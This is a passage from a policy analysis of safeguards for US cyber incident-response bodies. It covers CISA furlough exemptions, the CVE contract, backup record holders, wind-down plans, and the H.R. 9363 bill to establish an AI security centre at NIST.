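Congress could make furlough decisions less uncertain by specifying that staff must continue to receive and assess incident reports and issue warnings. The exemption should also cover the people who maintain the reporting system and contact lists, because analysts need working contact details to warn utilities.

CISA's most urgent work continued during the autumn 2025 shutdown. A legal exemption from shutdowns would make such work more dependable and also cover reports that seem less urgent but might turn out to matter.

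The exemption would not get anyone paid on time. The 2026 DHS funding lapse covered more than five two-week pay periods. In a lapse that long, some of the people the exemption is meant to keep might resign before they were paid.

### Contracts with long notice and transferable data

The contract for the CVE programme nearly lapsed in April 2025. A better contract would require CISA to announce six months before expiry whether it intended to renew, and would require MITRE to help a successor take over the programme's data and systems.

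Anyone can copy the published CVE records, but unpublished entries and the systems that hundreds of numbering organisations use would be harder to transfer. A successor would also need those organisations' cooperation, so a contract should require a rehearsal of the transfer with them.

CISA generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated, so a notice clause would give users time to prepare but could not guarantee that the programme would continue. The terms should also be public.

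### A second holder of records and contacts

Another organisation could keep copies of CISA's contact lists and technical warnings, and answer calls if CISA could not. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already does something similar for part of the CVE programme.

CISA could have reduced its dependence on David Stern for ransomware warnings by having a second person work with the researchers who supplied his tips. Sharing his contact list would have been only a first step, because the researchers would have needed to meet and work with that person before Stern left.

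Each extra copy of a confidential report makes a leak more likely, so companies should be able to choose whether a second organisation receives their logs. Names, telephone numbers and anonymised descriptions could go to that organisation by default. The second organisation also needs its own funding. MS-ISAC could not fully serve as a second holder in 2025 because it lost its federal support the same year CISA lost staff.

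### A written wind-down plan

A wind-down plan applies if other safeguards fail. It should establish who takes over open cases, who tells reporters, where the records go and how long the old telephone number will work.

DHS gave little sign of having such a plan when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board during an inquiry, or when it ended CIPAC, the forum for private meetings with industry, without replacing it.

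When the first Congress set up executive departments in 1789, it provided for the custody of an official's papers if the president removed that official. The majority in *Slaughter* treated this provision as evidence that the president could dismiss subordinates. It also suggests that Congress expected the records to survive an official's removal.

A plan takes little effort to write, but people have to rehearse it. At least one person responsible for it should work outside the unit that might close, because staff who lose email access on the day they are dismissed cannot hand anything over.

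### The bill to put the AI centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give the AI centre some of these safeguards. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte (Congresswoman Foushee's office, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026.

The text prepared for that meeting is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Under it, the commerce secretary would have to establish the centre at NIST within 60 days. The centre's main duties would be to:

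- test American and foreign AI systems for risks to national and economic security, with developers taking part by voluntary agreement;
- evaluate and improve defences against attacks such as jailbreaks, data leaks and hidden instructions;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and check whether companies adopt them;
- support the exchange of information about AI risks between outside organisations and federal agencies.

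The duty to exchange information comes closest to incident response, but the bill does not require the centre to take incident reports, answer them by a deadline or send anyone to help. The committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 9333, under which NIST would run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, according to Roll Call. Even if both bills became law, a company whose AI agent was causing damage would have no guarantee of federal help.

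The strongest protection in H.R. 9363 covers the information that developers give the centre. The centre could not publish it without the developer's consent, and nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This could ease the fear that a frank disclosure to the centre would lead to export controls from another part of the Commerce Department.

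The protection has gaps. It covers organisations with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate advanced AI systems, so it might exclude a hospital that uses such a system or an employee who reports a problem. The information must also relate to the director's listed duties, which do not explicitly mention incident reports. The bill does not prevent a victim from suing.

The director would gain a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have given the centre a role in the classified testing. The director could also publish evaluations. But the secretary would appoint the director, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so a director who published against the White House's wishes could lose the job.

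To help with recruitment, the secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right number.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but appropriators would still decide how much the centre received. For fiscal 2026 they provided "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call. If they did the same after the bill passed, the centre would have more legal duties and at most half the authorised money. Its director could still face a hiring freeze, and a funding lapse could send the staff home. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, wanted more money for the centre. He said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right amount was perhaps higher than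 the amendments before the committee proposed, one of which was for $100 million a year.

The section that creates the centre would also expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, a few months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. An expiry date forces Congress to review the centre, but an unrelated dispute can easily delay a renewal, as happened with the 2015 information-sharing law.

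The bill had evidently not become law by November, when the centre still had its old budget and the tasks it received in June 2025. After the committee's vote, Zoe Lofgren had hoped that the House would take up the package before the end of this Congress, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

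The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026) that covers many other parts of AI policy, could also put the centre into law. The draft would extend the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal 2035 and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

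A nine-year extension would help companies that share data more than another stopgap would. But overriding state laws is far more contentious than keeping a testing centre, and could hold up the whole package. Depending on the final wording, overriding them might also suspend California's requirement to report serious AI incidents before a federal one exists to replace it.

### Matching safeguards to risks

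The table shows which of the five routes each safeguard addresses.

| Safeguard | Route it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Mandate: protects the body's existence and core tasks | Money, staff, leadership, and outside contracts and laws |
| Named duty with deadlines | Mandate: makes neglect of a service visible | Money, staff, leadership, and outside contracts and laws |
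| Multi-year or fee funding | Money: covers lapses and late budgets | Slow spending by the department; staff, mandate, leadership, and outside contracts and laws |
| Fixed term for the head | Leadership: creates an expectation of continuity | Dismissal and long vacancies; money, staff, mandate, and outside contracts and laws |
| Civil service protection | Staff: makes dismissals harder | Resignations and abolished posts; money, mandate, leadership, and outside contracts and laws |
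| Furlough exemption for intake staff | Money: keeps core staff at work during a lapse | Late pay and budget cuts; staff, mandate, leadership, and outside contracts and laws |
| Contracts with long notice and transferable data | Outside contracts: gives users time to prepare | Laws that expire; money, staff, mandate and leadership |
| Second holder of records and contacts | Staff and outside contracts: preserves some knowledge after a loss | Government powers and classified access; money, mandate, leadership and laws that expire |
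| Written wind-down plan | All five: reduces the damage after a failure | All five: prevents none of the failures |
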